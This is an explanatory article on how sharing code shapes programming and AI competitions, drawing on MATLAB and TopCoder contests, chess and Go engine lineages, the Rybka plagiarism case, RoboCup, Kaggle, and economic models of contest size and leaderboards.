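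The MATLAB contests suggest that open code doesn't have to discourage people. Their entrants submitted about 20 programs each, against three in TopCoder's open group, although there was almost nothing to win. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, since most MATLAB entries were small edits to someone else's program. Gulley thinks the lack of valuable prizes helped: "An enterprise held together by reputation is easily damaged by cash." But contestants competing for reputation also face a conflict between sharing and winning. Miu found that some held back their best programs until the end so nobody would have time to copy them.

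Sharing code can also narrow the search, which would be a problem even if everyone worked just as hard. In a contest with two possible approaches, the first might score 50 immediately but never get past 70, while the second scores only 40 at the start but could reach 100 after many improvements. If all the code is open, nearly everyone will copy the program that scores 50, and the second approach may never get the work it needs. If the code is hidden, some people will carry on with the second approach because they happened to start there and can't see the details of anything better.

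In the TopCoder experiment, the open group converged on a very good approach, so it lost little by searching less widely. Miu and colleagues warn that groups won't always converge on a good approach, and that people may stick with a poor one largely because so much effort has already gone into it. A follow-up study by Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, suggests another reason for concern. Contestants who had once taken the lead had more influence on later programs, even through entries that weren't the best available and after accounting for their scores. This was true even when they had led only in a different contest.

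### When each rule should win

Boudreau and Lakhani caution that the better scores under intermediate disclosure may not carry over to other problems. Their reasoning suggests that each rule should do better under some conditions.

Intermediate disclosure should work best when people already know roughly which approach works and most of the remaining progress will come from many small improvements that add up. Improving a strong chess engine is largely this kind of problem. The rule also works better when people don't depend on the prize. Boudreau and Lakhani point to the Human Genome Project, in which more than a thousand scientists agreed to release their sequence data within 24 hours. They had guaranteed funding in return, so they gave up much less by sharing early than someone competing for a single prize would.

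Final disclosure should work better when nobody knows which approach is best and early scores are a poor guide to later ones. It also makes sense when a few experts have most of the relevant skill, because they would learn little from other people's code and an organiser may do better by giving them the strongest possible incentive to work hard.

Organisers can also change the rule partway through, so that people first develop different approaches and then combine them. The MATLAB organisers did something like this from 2004. In the TopCoder experiment, the mixed group had the highest median score of the three, at 24, but its best score was 83, compared with 100 for the open group. The mixed group had only one week to build on shared code, so a longer contest might have closed the gap, but one trial isn't enough to tell.

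### Does fast progress need many failures?

Miu and colleagues conclude from the MATLAB contests that people must accept high levels of failure to maximise technological progress. According to the University of St Andrews' *No pain, no gain*, they believe transformative innovation is possible only if people accept the risk of spectacular failure.

The data support a weaker claim, that contests that discouraged risky entries would probably have lost many of the leaps, and with them up to 40% of the progress. Safer entries usually failed too, as about 92% of tweaks didn't take the lead. Stockfish's developers similarly reject about 98% of the changes they test. But none of this shows that more failures lead to faster progress. Since 94% of entries failed to take the lead, contests with more entries also had more failures, and Miu found no sign that contests with more entries or more entrants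 improved more. This is a weak test, because there were only 19 contests and each set a different problem.

In the TopCoder experiment, the group with hidden code made 220 more submissions than the group with open code and tried eight more approaches, yet its best score was 29 points lower. In many of its failed attempts, people probably learned things a rival had already found out. A failed attempt is more useful to a contest when others can see it and avoid repeating it, which they can't do when code is hidden.

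In the 2020 study, Miu and colleagues also looked at how closely each of 1,964 contestants copied the leader. The most successful contestants mixed close copies with very different entries. Those who always submitted something very different hardly ever took the lead, and those who only made close copies rarely did. Part of this pattern may be a side effect of how much people submitted. Contestants who took the lead at some point made ten times as many entries as the others on average, which gave them more chances both to lead and to try different things. But even successful leaps often combined something new with other people's code. They took code directly from about three earlier entries on average, compared with two for successful tweaks.

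## How shared code spread through chess, Go, robot soccer and Kaggle

The MATLAB and TopCoder contests lasted a week or two, and their organisers decided who could read what. Outside such contests, programmers have borrowed from each other for decades with nobody in charge. Some copied code whose licence allowed it. Others rebuilt a method from a published paper, took ideas from a rival's program, or trained a neural network on a rival's data.

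### From Fruit and Glaurung to Stockfish

Fabien Letouzey, a French programmer, released the chess engine Fruit in March 2004, and it came second in the 2005 world championship. Its source code was public up to version 2.1, and other programmers built engines directly on it, including Toga II and Gambit Fruit. According to Chess Express' *free fruit* (2007), Letouzey then closed the source, mainly because he worried that people would enter versions of Fruit in competitions as their own work.

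Stockfish descends from Glaurung, an engine whose author, Tord Romstad, was posting its source code by November 2004, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Glaurung*. Four years later, Marco Costalba modified a copy of Glaurung 2.1 and released it as Stockfish 1.0. Smaug, Joona Kiiski's own derivative of Glaurung, merged into Stockfish in early 2009, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish*. Romstad joined the Stockfish project and let Glaurung lapse, although copying a project often splits its developers into rival camps.

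Stockfish is released under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone change, share or sell the program. According to Stockfish's *About*, anyone who distributes it must supply the full source code and release any changes on the same terms.

Fruit's influence on Stockfish is harder to trace. *Fruit 1.0 anniversary* (Letouzey, 2014) marked ten years since the first release. Costalba replied that reading Letouzey's newest engine had given him déjà vu, summed up the descent as "Fruit then Glaurung then Stockfish", and said Stockfish would not have existed without Fruit. An anniversary tribute doesn't show how much Stockfish owes to Fruit, but Costalba knew the code as well as anyone. He also asked how Letouzey had generated a table of random numbers that Stockfish had copied verbatim from Polyglot, Letouzey's opening-book program, which had puzzled him for years.

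### The Rybka case

In December 2005, a few months after Fruit 2.1 came out, Vasik Rajlich released the chess engine Rybka 1.0 beta. In March 2011, fourteen chess programmers sent an open letter of complaint to the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the world championships, pointing out that versions before 1.0 beta had been hundreds of Elo points weaker. By then Rybka had won four world titles in a row.

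Part of the suspicion came from a third engine, Strelka, which appeared in 2007 and gave the same analysis as Rybka in many positions. Van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues recount in *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions* that Strelka's author said he had based it on Fruit, while Rajlich said its source code made it obvious that Strelka was a clone of Rybka. If both were right, Rybka must have been a lot like Fruit. Letouzey examined Strelka's code and found that someone had retyped all of it and added some new ideas. He called it a rewrite of Fruit's algorithms, "similar to a translation". The line-matching that Miu and colleagues used on the MATLAB contests would probably miss much of this kind of copying.

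In June 2011 the ICGA's board voted 5–0 that Rajlich had plagiarised Fruit and another engine, Crafty. Levy (2011), in *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships*, announced that the association was annulling Rybka's four titles, demanding the prize money back and banning Rajlich for life. The board held that he had broken a rule requiring each program to be its developers' original work and teams to name the other authors if their code derived from someone else's. The rule allowed some borrowing. Cluster Toga, a version of the Fruit derivative Toga, played in the 2008 championship and moved up to third place when Rybka lost the title.

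Rajlich told the ICGA that Rybka's source code was original and that the code presented as Rybka's was not Rybka's. He also said he had often acknowledged using many of Fruit's ideas. ChessBase's *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)* objects that the panel relied on a report by a small secretariat, so a misleading report would have guaranteed a guilty verdict. The website rebel13.nl argues that the rules of the time let a tournament director inspect code and act on suspicions during an event, but let nobody change the results afterwards.

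Some of the accusers also had something to gain. Anthony Cozzie, who signed the open letter, inherited the 2007 title with his engine Zappa. Van den Herik and colleagues aren't neutral either, since David Levy, the ICGA's president, was one of them. None of this makes the evidence wrong, but the rule didn't define how closely a program could follow another's algorithms before it counted as "derived from" the other's code.

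An earlier case shows how much could depend on the entry form. At the 2006 championship, the ICGA expelled an engine called LION++ after four rounds because it wasn't original work. Its team had credited Fruit's author, Letouzey, in the program's comments but not on the entry form, because they had misread the rule. Rybka shared second place in the same event, and the ICGA took five years to act against its programmer, who it found had hidden his debt to Fruit.

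The ICGA has since rewritten the rule. The 2013 version, as quoted by van den Herik and colleagues, allows entrants to include other people's code if they declare it and have a legal right to use it. Entrants must keep their source code for a year after the event, and the director may test any program for similarity to others. This rule is better for a field with strong open engines because the offence is now hiding borrowed code, which is easier to define than unoriginality.

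### A neural network from shogi

Programmers of engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had borrowed from Stockfish for years. A chess or shogi engine consists mainly of a search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function, which scores the positions the search reaches. Motohiro Isozaki's YaneuraOu combined an adapted version of Stockfish's search with evaluation functions that others had written for shogi. It won the 2019 world computer shogi championship, and Chessprogramming wiki's *YaneuraOu* reports that 16 other entrants, including the second and third, listed it among their libraries.

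In 2018 Yu Nasu had introduced a new kind of evaluation function for shogi, called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". In the first chess version, each half of the network's input describes the board relative to one of the kings. For every combination of a king's square and another piece's type, colour and square there is one input, which is on or off. This gives

$$64 \times (64 \times 10 + 1) = 41{,}024$$

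inputs per half, of which at most about 30 are on at once. The first layer adds up the weights of the active inputs to produce 256 numbers. When a knight moves, one input turns off and another turns on, so the engine only has to subtract one set of 256 weights and add another. That takes 512 operations instead of up to 7,680 for the whole sum. The program has to recalculate a half from scratch only when its king moves. The rest of the network is small, so an ordinary processor can run it without a graphics card.

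Hisayori Noda, who goes by Nodchip, put NNUE into Stockfish in 2019, partly to give back to the project. Few chess programmers noticed until May 2020, when an enthusiast named Henk Drost asked Noda for a working copy and announced it on a chess forum. The new version examined only about half as many positions per second but was soon winning. In August, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a lead over the hand-written evaluation of 93 Elo points in 60,000 games on one processor thread and 89 points in 40,000 games on eight. A year earlier, Isozaki had predicted a gain of about 100 points, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*.

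The chess version still had traces of shogi. The "+ 1" in the formula above is left over from a rule that lets shogi players return captured pieces to the board. The code also rotated the board to show it from Black's side, which works for shogi, but a chess position has to be mirrored.

Stockfish's contributors had thousands of processor cores and a very reliable test, but they had mostly used them to refine an evaluation function written by hand. The shogi programmers, who competed separately on a different game, had tried a different approach. Their invention was fairly easy to bring back to Stockfish because they had built on its search. This fits the idea behind Miu's small experiment, that groups working apart for a while will find things a single group misses, although her own groups didn't show it. But this is only one case, and it is famous because it worked.

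NNUE spread quickly from Stockfish to other engines. Its code was easy to separate from the rest of the program, and one or two people could train a good network in a few days. *The future of computer chess tournaments* notes that The Baron was the only engine without a neural network at the 2022 world championships in Vienna, and that it lost all its games in the open-hardware event.

### Stockfish against ChessBase

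When a network is easy to swap, someone can also put a new one into Stockfish and sell the result. In February 2021 the German company ChessBase began selling Fat Fritz 2, which it advertised as the "new number 1" engine, with a massive new network. In Lichess' *Fat Fritz 2 is a rip-off*, several open-source chess organisations said the engine was just Stockfish with a different network and minimal changes, none of which seemed to make it stronger. The Stockfish team released Stockfish 13 within days.

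The GPL allows people to charge for software, so charging money was not the offence. The organisations objected to the claim of novelty, while the Stockfish team based its legal case on the licence. The team reported in its December 2022 announcement of Stockfish 15.1 that it had enforced the GPL against ChessBase, and the dispute ended in a settlement.

Letouzey had also released Fruit 2.1 under the GPL, and the open letter of 2011 accused Rybka of breaching that licence. He had closed his source to prevent copying, while the Stockfish developers kept theirs open and enforced the licence. A copyright licence protects code but not ideas, so nobody owed Yu Nasu anything for the idea of NNUE, and the Stockfish team chose to name him and 14 others in its announcement. A licence is also hard to enforce against someone who copies in secret and releases only a compiled program, since the developers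 first have to prove the copying.

### Go: from papers to open programs

In Go, the most important method of the 2000s, now called Monte Carlo tree search, spread mainly through papers. Programmers had struggled for decades to write a good evaluation function for Go, because it is hard to tell who is ahead in the middle of a game. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone used this method instead. To judge a position, it played many games from there to the end with largely random moves, counted the wins, and gradually concentrated on the moves that did best.

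Such a program has to decide how often to try a move that looks bad after only a few games. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for this in the same year. At each turn, the program picks the move with the highest value of

$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where w is the number of wins in n games with that move, N is the number of games from the position, and c is a constant. Suppose one move has won 60 games of 100 and another 5 of 10. With c = 1, the first scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the second 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries the second one next, because it knows much less about it. The programmers of MoGo, a French rival of Crazy Stone, quickly adopted the rule, and other Go programmers followed with versions of their own.

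The method was short enough to explain in a paper, so nobody needed a rival's source code to use it. That may be one reason Go had less trouble with clones. Levy wrote that copying had also increased in Go programming, but much less than in chess.

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described how its program AlphaGo Zero had learned Go entirely by playing against itself. DeepMind published the method without the code or the trained network, so anyone who wanted a similar program had to repeat the training, and computing power became the obstacle. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had already written a Go program called Leela, wrote an open-source version, Leela Zero. Volunteers' computers played the training games, which took an enormous amount of computation.

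David Wu's open-source program KataGo later greatly reduced the computing power this kind of training needed. Leela Zero's network learned to predict which moves the search preferred and who won each game. KataGo's network also learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end, so each game gives it hundreds of results to learn from instead of one. In its training games, KataGo plays most moves after a quick search and uses long searches for only a random minority, which lets it finish more games with the same computing power. Wu published the code and a description of these changes, so others could test them or use them elsewhere.

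### Training on a rival's data

Pascutto's work in Go also led back to chess as the starting point for Leela Chess Zero, an open engine with a much larger network than Stockfish's. Leela has been one of Stockfish's main rivals in the Top Chess Engine Competition since early 2019. Its developers nevertheless gave the Stockfish team billions of positions with Leela's evaluations, which the team used with billions of its own to train the network in Stockfish 14. When the Stockfish team announced that version, it called the free use of both datasets essential.

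In effect, Stockfish's small, fast network learns to imitate the evaluations of a large, slow one. Stockfish has come to rely on this more over time. Version 18 had more than 100 billion of Leela's evaluations available for training, and for version 19, according to Stockfish, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions. Leela's team could share its work more easily than a company could, because both projects depend on volunteers and give their engines away, so neither loses sales when the other wins.

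Stockfish 18 also took an important idea from smaller engines. Its network has "threat inputs", which encode which pieces attack which others, while the older network had to infer this from the positions of the pieces. The code change of November 2025, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), links to earlier versions of the idea in three other open engines, Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess. Monty was probably the first to share it, because one of its changes is described there as the "initial threat input" code, although "initial" could just mean the first of Monty's own three changes.

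It took over half a year and more than 11,000 messages of discussion to turn the idea into an improvement to Stockfish. Based on wins and losses, the final version gained about 2 Elo points in the short test, 4 in the long one and 7 in a third with even more thinking time. PlentyChess, a rival engine, had made its code public, and its developer is one of ten people credited as co-authors of the change to Stockfish.

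### Robot soccer's common base

A new team in RoboCup's two-dimensional simulation league needs a lot of code just to exchange messages with the simulator, keep in time with it and estimate where the players are from incomplete information. Akiyama and Nakashima's *HELIOS Base* presents a free package that handles all this, so that newcomers can concentrate on teamwork. The package includes a sample team called agent2d, a visual debugger and a formation editor. Akiyama's own team, HELIOS, has won the league.

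The Australian team Gliders won the league in 2016 with a program built on agent2d and parts of another team's code. To show others how to improve on agent2d, its developers later released a program called Gliders2d in six steps, starting from agent2d. They played each version 1,000 times against three opponents. The table gives the average goal difference per game.

| Version | Change | Against agent2d | Against Gliders' 2013 team | Against HELIOS, 2018 champion |
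|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None (agent2d itself) | 0 | −5.5 | −12.7 |
| 1.1 | Players run harder in certain situations | About 0 | −2.7 | −6.9 |
| 1.2 | More pressure on the player with the ball | 1.3 | −1.1 | −6.5 |
| 1.3 | Better choice of where to move the ball | 1.6 | Little change | Little change |
| 1.4 | Attackers move into open space | 2.4 | −1.0 | −6.4 |
| 1.5 | Defenders and midfielders stay deeper | 3.2 | −0.3 | −4.4 |
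| 1.6 | Riskier passes | 4.2 | −0.2 | −4.3 |

Version 1.1 added four instructions to a single file. This change produced about 70% of the total improvement against HELIOS and over half of the improvement against the 2013 team, but made hardly any difference against agent2d, the common base. A team that tested its ideas only against agent2d would probably have discarded the most valuable one. Fishtest can miss valuable changes in the same way, because it plays Stockfish only against near-copies of itself.

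By adding six published changes to the base, a newcomer could almost match a good team from five years earlier, but the resulting program still lost to the reigning champion by more than four goals a game.

### What B-Human gives away

The Bremen team B-Human publishes its code every year. Röfer and Laue list three exceptions: the program that decides how the robots behave in a game, some special kicks, and anything that belongs to a student's unfinished thesis. Teams that use the published code must say so on the league's mailing list before their next competition and replace more than one major part. Röfer and Laue considered this the best compromise between helping the league and keeping it from filling with B-Human clones.

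By 2013 at least seven teams had built on B-Human's whole system, and seven more had used parts of it, most often the walking code. One of them, UT Austin Villa from the University of Texas, won the 2012 world title with robots that walked using B-Human's 2011 code. It beat B-Human in the final, the only official match B-Human had ever lost. Other teams had not sent B-Human any bug fixes.

B-Human had its own reasons to publish, even if the teams that use its code seem to be free-riding. New students join every year, and the report that goes with each release teaches them how the system works. Publishing hasn't kept the team from winning either. *B-Human Code Release Documentation 2026* (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen world titles. A rival who copies last year's release is always a year behind, and B-Human has the knowledge behind the code whether or not it publishes.

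Code has also moved between leagues. Team DARwIn won the small-robot class of the Humanoid League three years in a row with software first developed for the Standard Platform League, and many of its competitors then cloned that software. Neither the organisers nor the teams can tell who is using whose work, according to *Announcement of code and hardware usage*, a proposal on the Humanoid League's forum. Like the ICGA's newer rule, the proposal is meant to make copying visible rather than ban it. Each team would have to declare borrowed code separately for every part of its software, describe its own changes, and do the same for robots or components bought or copied from others. Teams that failed to acknowledge borrowed software could lose points in later applications or be disqualified.

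### Kaggle's notebooks and XGBoost

Kaggle entrants share most of their code through public notebooks, which are web pages that combine a program with its output and the author's comments. Other entrants can copy a notebook, change a few lines and submit the result, much as people did in the MATLAB contests. This spreads ordinary good practice during a contest. The best ideas tend to come out only after the deadline, when winners often post descriptions of their methods because sharing them can no longer hurt their chances of a prize.

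XGBoost, a free program that Tianqi Chen began at the University of Washington, became popular on Kaggle from 2014. It builds a prediction out of many small decision trees, each of which learns to correct the errors of the trees before it:

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x)$$

F is the prediction so far, h is the new tree, and η is a small number that limits how much any one tree can change the prediction. Suppose a house sold for $300,000 and the existing trees predict $260,000. The next tree might estimate the remaining error at $30,000. With η = 0.1, the program adds $3,000 to the prediction, and later trees correct more of the error. The general method was already well known, but XGBoost was fast, worked on many kinds of tables without much preparation, and penalised overly complicated trees.

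Kaggle entrants could recommend XGBoost to each other without giving up much of their advantage, because it was a general tool and not a solution to any one contest. They still had to decide what information to feed it and how to combine it with other models. Its popularity among winners is weak evidence of how much it helped them, because once nearly everyone uses a tool, most winners will have used it whether or not it helped.

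### Does a common base make entrants alike?

Another RoboCup team that shares its code has criticized the effects of sharing. MacAlpine and Stone (2016), in *UT Austin Villa RoboCup 3D Simulation Base Code Release*, write that close to 90% of teams in the two-dimensional league had come to use agent2d, which let them compete without writing any code of their own. In their view, this had effectively eliminated the teams' original programs and left the league with many similar ones. When they released the code of their three-dimensional team, which had won four of the previous five championships, they removed the strategy, the best kicks and the settings for fast walking. They had described all of these in papers, so a determined newcomer could rebuild them.

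The complaint is plausible, but MacAlpine and Stone don't measure how similarly the teams play. Nobody knows how many of those teams would have entered without agent2d, and a student group that spends its first year writing code to handle network messages doesn't add much variety either. Gliders started from the same base code as the other teams and still became champion.

When teams share one component, the competition can also shift to another. In 2009 the top three teams in the Standard Platform League had each written their own walking software, and the robots that walked best usually won. A few years later many teams used some version of B-Human's walking software. As walking became less of an advantage, teams had more reason to work on passing and positioning, which had hardly mattered when most robots kept falling over.

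For a while, open code raised the standard of computer chess without making it much easier to take part in the championship. Anyone could study Stockfish, but the championship's originality rule made it risky to enter a program that resembled it. The Chessprogramming wiki predicted that the number of entrants would keep falling.

The case for sharing is strongest for the parts that every entrant needs and few want to write, such as communication with a simulator or a reliable way to walk. It is weaker for strategy, where a ready-made answer may discourage people from looking for a better one. B-Human and UT Austin Villa both roughly followed this division, sharing the first kind of code and holding back the second. Keeping some programs independent may also produce ideas that others can use, as seems to have happened in chess. While Stockfish was training on Leela's evaluations, Monty's developers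 discarded the networks from their first version and trained the later ones only on games their own engine had played. Stockfish's threat inputs seem to have originated in Monty.

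## Prizes, rankings and the number of entrants

A newcomer who enters a robot soccer league with a lightly edited copy of agent2d may not bring any new ideas. Whether extra entrants help depends partly on what the organiser wants. A company that runs a prediction contest mainly needs one excellent model, so it can tolerate hundreds of poor ones. But each new entrant makes the others less likely to win the prize, so they may work less.

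### Why the best score can rise while the average falls

Suppose entrants' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of n entrants then has an expected score of μ + σeₙ, where

$$e_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The expression φ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ covers the case where one particular entrant scores x and all the others score less. This is multiplied by n because any of the n entrants could be the best.

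The value of eₙ is about 1.54 for 10 entrants, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, the best of 10 entrants should score about 65 and the best of 1,000 about 82. Even if the larger crowd discourages people so much that the mean falls to 45, the best of 1,000 should score about 77, well above the best of 10. The returns diminish quickly. Going from 10 entrants to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations to the expected best score, and the next 900 entrants add only 0.73.

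Real entrants aren't independent, because they read the same papers and use the same software. If a shared factor gives every pair of scores a correlation of ρ, it raises or lowers all the scores together. Only the remaining variation separates them, so the expected gain shrinks to σ√(1 − ρ)eₙ.

| Correlation between entrants | 10 entrants | 100 entrants | 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
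| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.03 |

*Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean.*

If entrants' scores have a correlation of 0.75, a contest with 1,000 entrants gains only about as much from its size as one with 12 independent entrants. Copying the same code reduces variety, so if sharing raises the correlation from 0 to 0.75 in a contest with 1,000 entrants, it must also raise the average score by roughly 1.6 standard deviations to leave the best score no worse. With 10 entrants, it only has to raise the average by about 0.8. Sharing can raise the average enough, and may have done so in the TopCoder disclosure experiment, where the group with open code searched more narrowly but still got the best score.

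The number of entrants can also overstate how many people are seriously competing. The 57 Kaggle contests that Lemus and Marshall (2020) analysed in *Dynamic Tournament Design* drew an average of 894 teams each, but the top-scoring quarter of teams made 60% of the submissions.

### Why more rivals can weaken effort

Economists used to advise organisers to keep contests small. In a model that Curtis Taylor published in 1995, entrants pay for repeated attempts, each of which produces an innovation of random quality, and the best innovation at the deadline wins. With more rivals, each entrant is less likely to win and has less reason to pay for another attempt. Fullerton and McAfee argued in 1999 that the ideal number of entrants could be as low as two, since two equal firms have to compete but each still has a 50% chance of winning.

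Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, agree that each entrant does less as the field grows. But they point out that an organiser often cares only about the best entry, and that the best entry can improve anyway. Their clearest example is a problem that people can solve only by trial and error. If the prize is A and each trial costs c, each of n equally able entrants runs

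$$m = \frac{A\,(n-1)}{c\,n^2}$$

trials. With a $1,000 prize and trials that cost $10, two entrants run 25 trials each, or 50 in total. Ten entrants run 9 each, or 90 in total, and 100 entrants run about one each, or 99 in total. The best result depends on the total number of trials, so it keeps improving, although hardly at all beyond the first few dozen entrants. By then the entrants are spending almost as much as the prize is worth. If there is also a fixed cost of $10 to take part, only ten entrants can expect to break even.

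When skill matters more than luck, the expected best score changes with the number of entrants as

$$s \ln n - r\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where s measures how widely skill varies and r how much effort improves an entry. The first term is the benefit of drawing from a larger pool of people, and the second is the loss from reduced effort. The loss can never exceed r, while the benefit keeps growing. If s is at least half of r, every additional entrant helps.

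These results partly reflect the distribution that Terwiesch and Xu chose, which produces many more extremely good entrants than a normal distribution. Under their assumption, the best of 1,000 entrants is 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for a normal distribution. With a normal distribution, the benefit would still eventually exceed the loss, but it might take far more entrants. Terwiesch and Xu also treat everyone's trials as independent, so nobody wastes money on something a rival has already tried. If the organiser cares about the average entry, perhaps because it plans to combine many of them, letting everyone in is no longer the best policy in any of their cases.

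### Tests with randomly assigned rivals

TopCoder's regular contests provided a natural test. In each, several hundred people had 75 minutes to solve three programming problems. The company divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20, at random in the later years, and ranked each room separately. The total rarely divided evenly and some people didn't show up, so some rooms had 15 or 16 people while others working on the same problems had 20.

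Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used 9,661 sets of results from these rooms, covering 645 problems. Each additional rival lowered a room's average score, typically 283, by about 5 points. Extra rivals raised the best score when it was unclear how to solve a problem, but lowered it when a standard method existed.

The researchers measured this uncertainty by counting the fields of knowledge that each problem drew on. In one simple problem, entrants had to work out how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 solutions were correct. Another problem, about basketball tactics, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. An extra entrant will probably submit the same solution as everyone else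 on the first problem but may find something new on the second.

The measure is imperfect, since problems that combine several fields may simply be harder. Scores did vary more on these problems. The highest-rated person in a room also won less often, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. A bigger limitation is the narrow range of room sizes. Going from 15 to 20 independent normal draws raises the expected best by only 0.13 standard deviations, so the study compares a small benefit with a small cost. Its results don't show whether an organiser should admit 20 people or 1,000.

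*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015), a follow-up study of who was discouraged, tracked 2,775 people through 755 of these contests, all with cash prizes. It estimated that when the number of people in a room rose from 17 to 19, those with the lowest skill ratings scored about the same, most people did worse, and those with the highest ratings did better.

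The theory they were testing predicts this pattern. The weakest entrants have almost no chance of winning, so another rival changes little for them. Those in the middle face another close competitor, which lowers their return on hard work. The best entrants can usually beat the rest comfortably, and they work a little harder to stay ahead. Over 95% of the observations came from people below the skill level at which the effect turned positive. But the few above it are the most likely to produce the best entry, so the drop in the average overstates the harm to an organiser who wants one excellent solution. However, the researchers inferred effort from scores, and a 75-minute contest leaves less room to slack off or give up than a three-month one.

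### Does a live ranking help?

A public leaderboard shows entrants how strong the competition is. This may lead someone far behind to give up, but it may also keep someone working who would otherwise have stopped, thinking their score was good enough.

All 57 Kaggle contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall couldn't compare them with real contests that had none. They built a model in which each submission takes effort and receives a random score, which tends to be higher for stronger teams. After each submission, a team decides whether another is worth the effort. The researchers fitted the model to each contest, then simulated that contest with rivals' scores hidden. On average, the leaderboard produced about 21% more submissions and a top score 1.7% higher. The extra submissions came mainly from the stronger teams. In about a fifth of the contests, though, the leaderboard lowered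 the top score.

According to the model, a leaderboard increases participation most when submissions are expensive compared with the prize and strong teams' scores vary widely. If submissions are expensive, people who can't see their rivals' scores tend to stop too early. Widely varying scores make the lead change often, which gives people who are behind more reason to keep trying.

The contests' records fit the idea that strong and weak teams react differently. After a sharp rise in the leading score, teams that eventually finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more often, while the others submitted about 4% less often. This gap may be partly circular, because teams that work harder after a setback are more likely to finish in the top ten. Jumps in the leading score came at a steady rate, so these teams, unlike some MATLAB contestants, don't seem to have saved their best work for the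 deadline. Kaggle's leaderboard shows a team's score but not its code, so teams have less reason to hide good work.

Lemus and Marshall then ran 44 contests on Kaggle for students at the University of Illinois. They invited five students to each, gave them ten days to fill in the missing values of a mathematical function, and offered each winner a $50 gift card. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. These received about 39 submissions each, compared with about 8 in the others, and their top scores were about a third higher.

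This effect is much larger than the one in the model, possibly because the contests without a leaderboard withheld more than the ranking. Lemus and Marshall write that these contests gave players no feedback. If that means students couldn't see even their own scores, they had little to gain from submitting again, and the experiment tested the value of having any feedback, not just a ranking.

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, found the opposite in a laboratory at Purdue University. They paired up 96 students for contests of ten rounds. In each round, a student could pay $1 for a random score, and the student with the best score at the end won $10. Students always knew their own scores, and in half of the contests they also saw the leading score.

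| | Rivals' scores hidden | Leading score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Two players: predicted draws per contest | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Two players: actual draws | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Four players, $30 prize: predicted draws | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Four players, $30 prize: actual draws | 18.8 | 14.9 |

In the two-player contests, the winning score was also higher, on average, when the students couldn't see who was leading.

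In the last round, a student who is behind should pay $1 for a draw only if the chance of overtaking the leader is at least 10%, since the prize is $10. The leader has even less reason to pay, because a new draw is wasted if the other student fails to catch up. Hudja and colleagues' formula implies that the leader should draw only if the chance of improving on the current score is at least 45%. When a leaderboard shows that the leading score is high, both students can safely stop. Without a leaderboard, the leader keeps drawing for fear of being behind, and the other student keeps drawing because they don't know they probably can't catch up.

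### Why the leaderboard results differ

The length of the contest is one likely reason. With ten rounds, a student who falls behind has little time to recover. Hudja and colleagues calculate that with enough rounds the prediction reverses and a leaderboard leads to more draws. A typical Kaggle contest lasts about three months, and its stronger teams make about 40 submissions each, so even under this theory a leaderboard may lead to more draws there. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Innovation Contests* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2019) had earlier made the broader claim that leaderboards reduce effort in contests with a fixed ending date.

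The laboratory and Kaggle also differed in the players' abilities. All the students in the laboratory drew scores from the same distribution, so a rival's high score on the leaderboard reflected only luck. On Kaggle some teams are consistently better than others, so a leaderboard can encourage stronger teams to continue and lead weaker teams to stop.

The cost of an attempt probably doesn't explain the difference. An attempt cost 10% of the prize in the laboratory, while Lemus and Marshall put the average cost of a Kaggle submission at $171, or about 0.6% of the average prize. By their reasoning, a leaderboard should have been more useful in the laboratory, where attempts cost more relative to the prize, but it wasn't. Neither group varied the length of the contest or the spread of ability in its experiments, so how much each contributed is unknown.

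Both models also treat scores as random draws, so entrants can't learn anything from a rival's high score. In a real contest, a high score may show that a better solution exists, even if nobody else can see the code. This would tend to favour leaderboards, especially on problems where people don't know how much improvement is possible.

### Paying for progress during a contest

Organisers can also change when they pay. Most Kaggle contests pay only for the final ranking, which gives entrants little reason to work hard early, because rivals have months to overtake them. Lemus and Marshall (2025), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, propose paying part of the money earlier, either to whoever leads on a set date or to the first entrant to reach a set score. Netflix's annual Progress Prizes did something similar. The $100 million XPRIZE for carbon removal offered up to 15 teams $1 million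 each after the first year.

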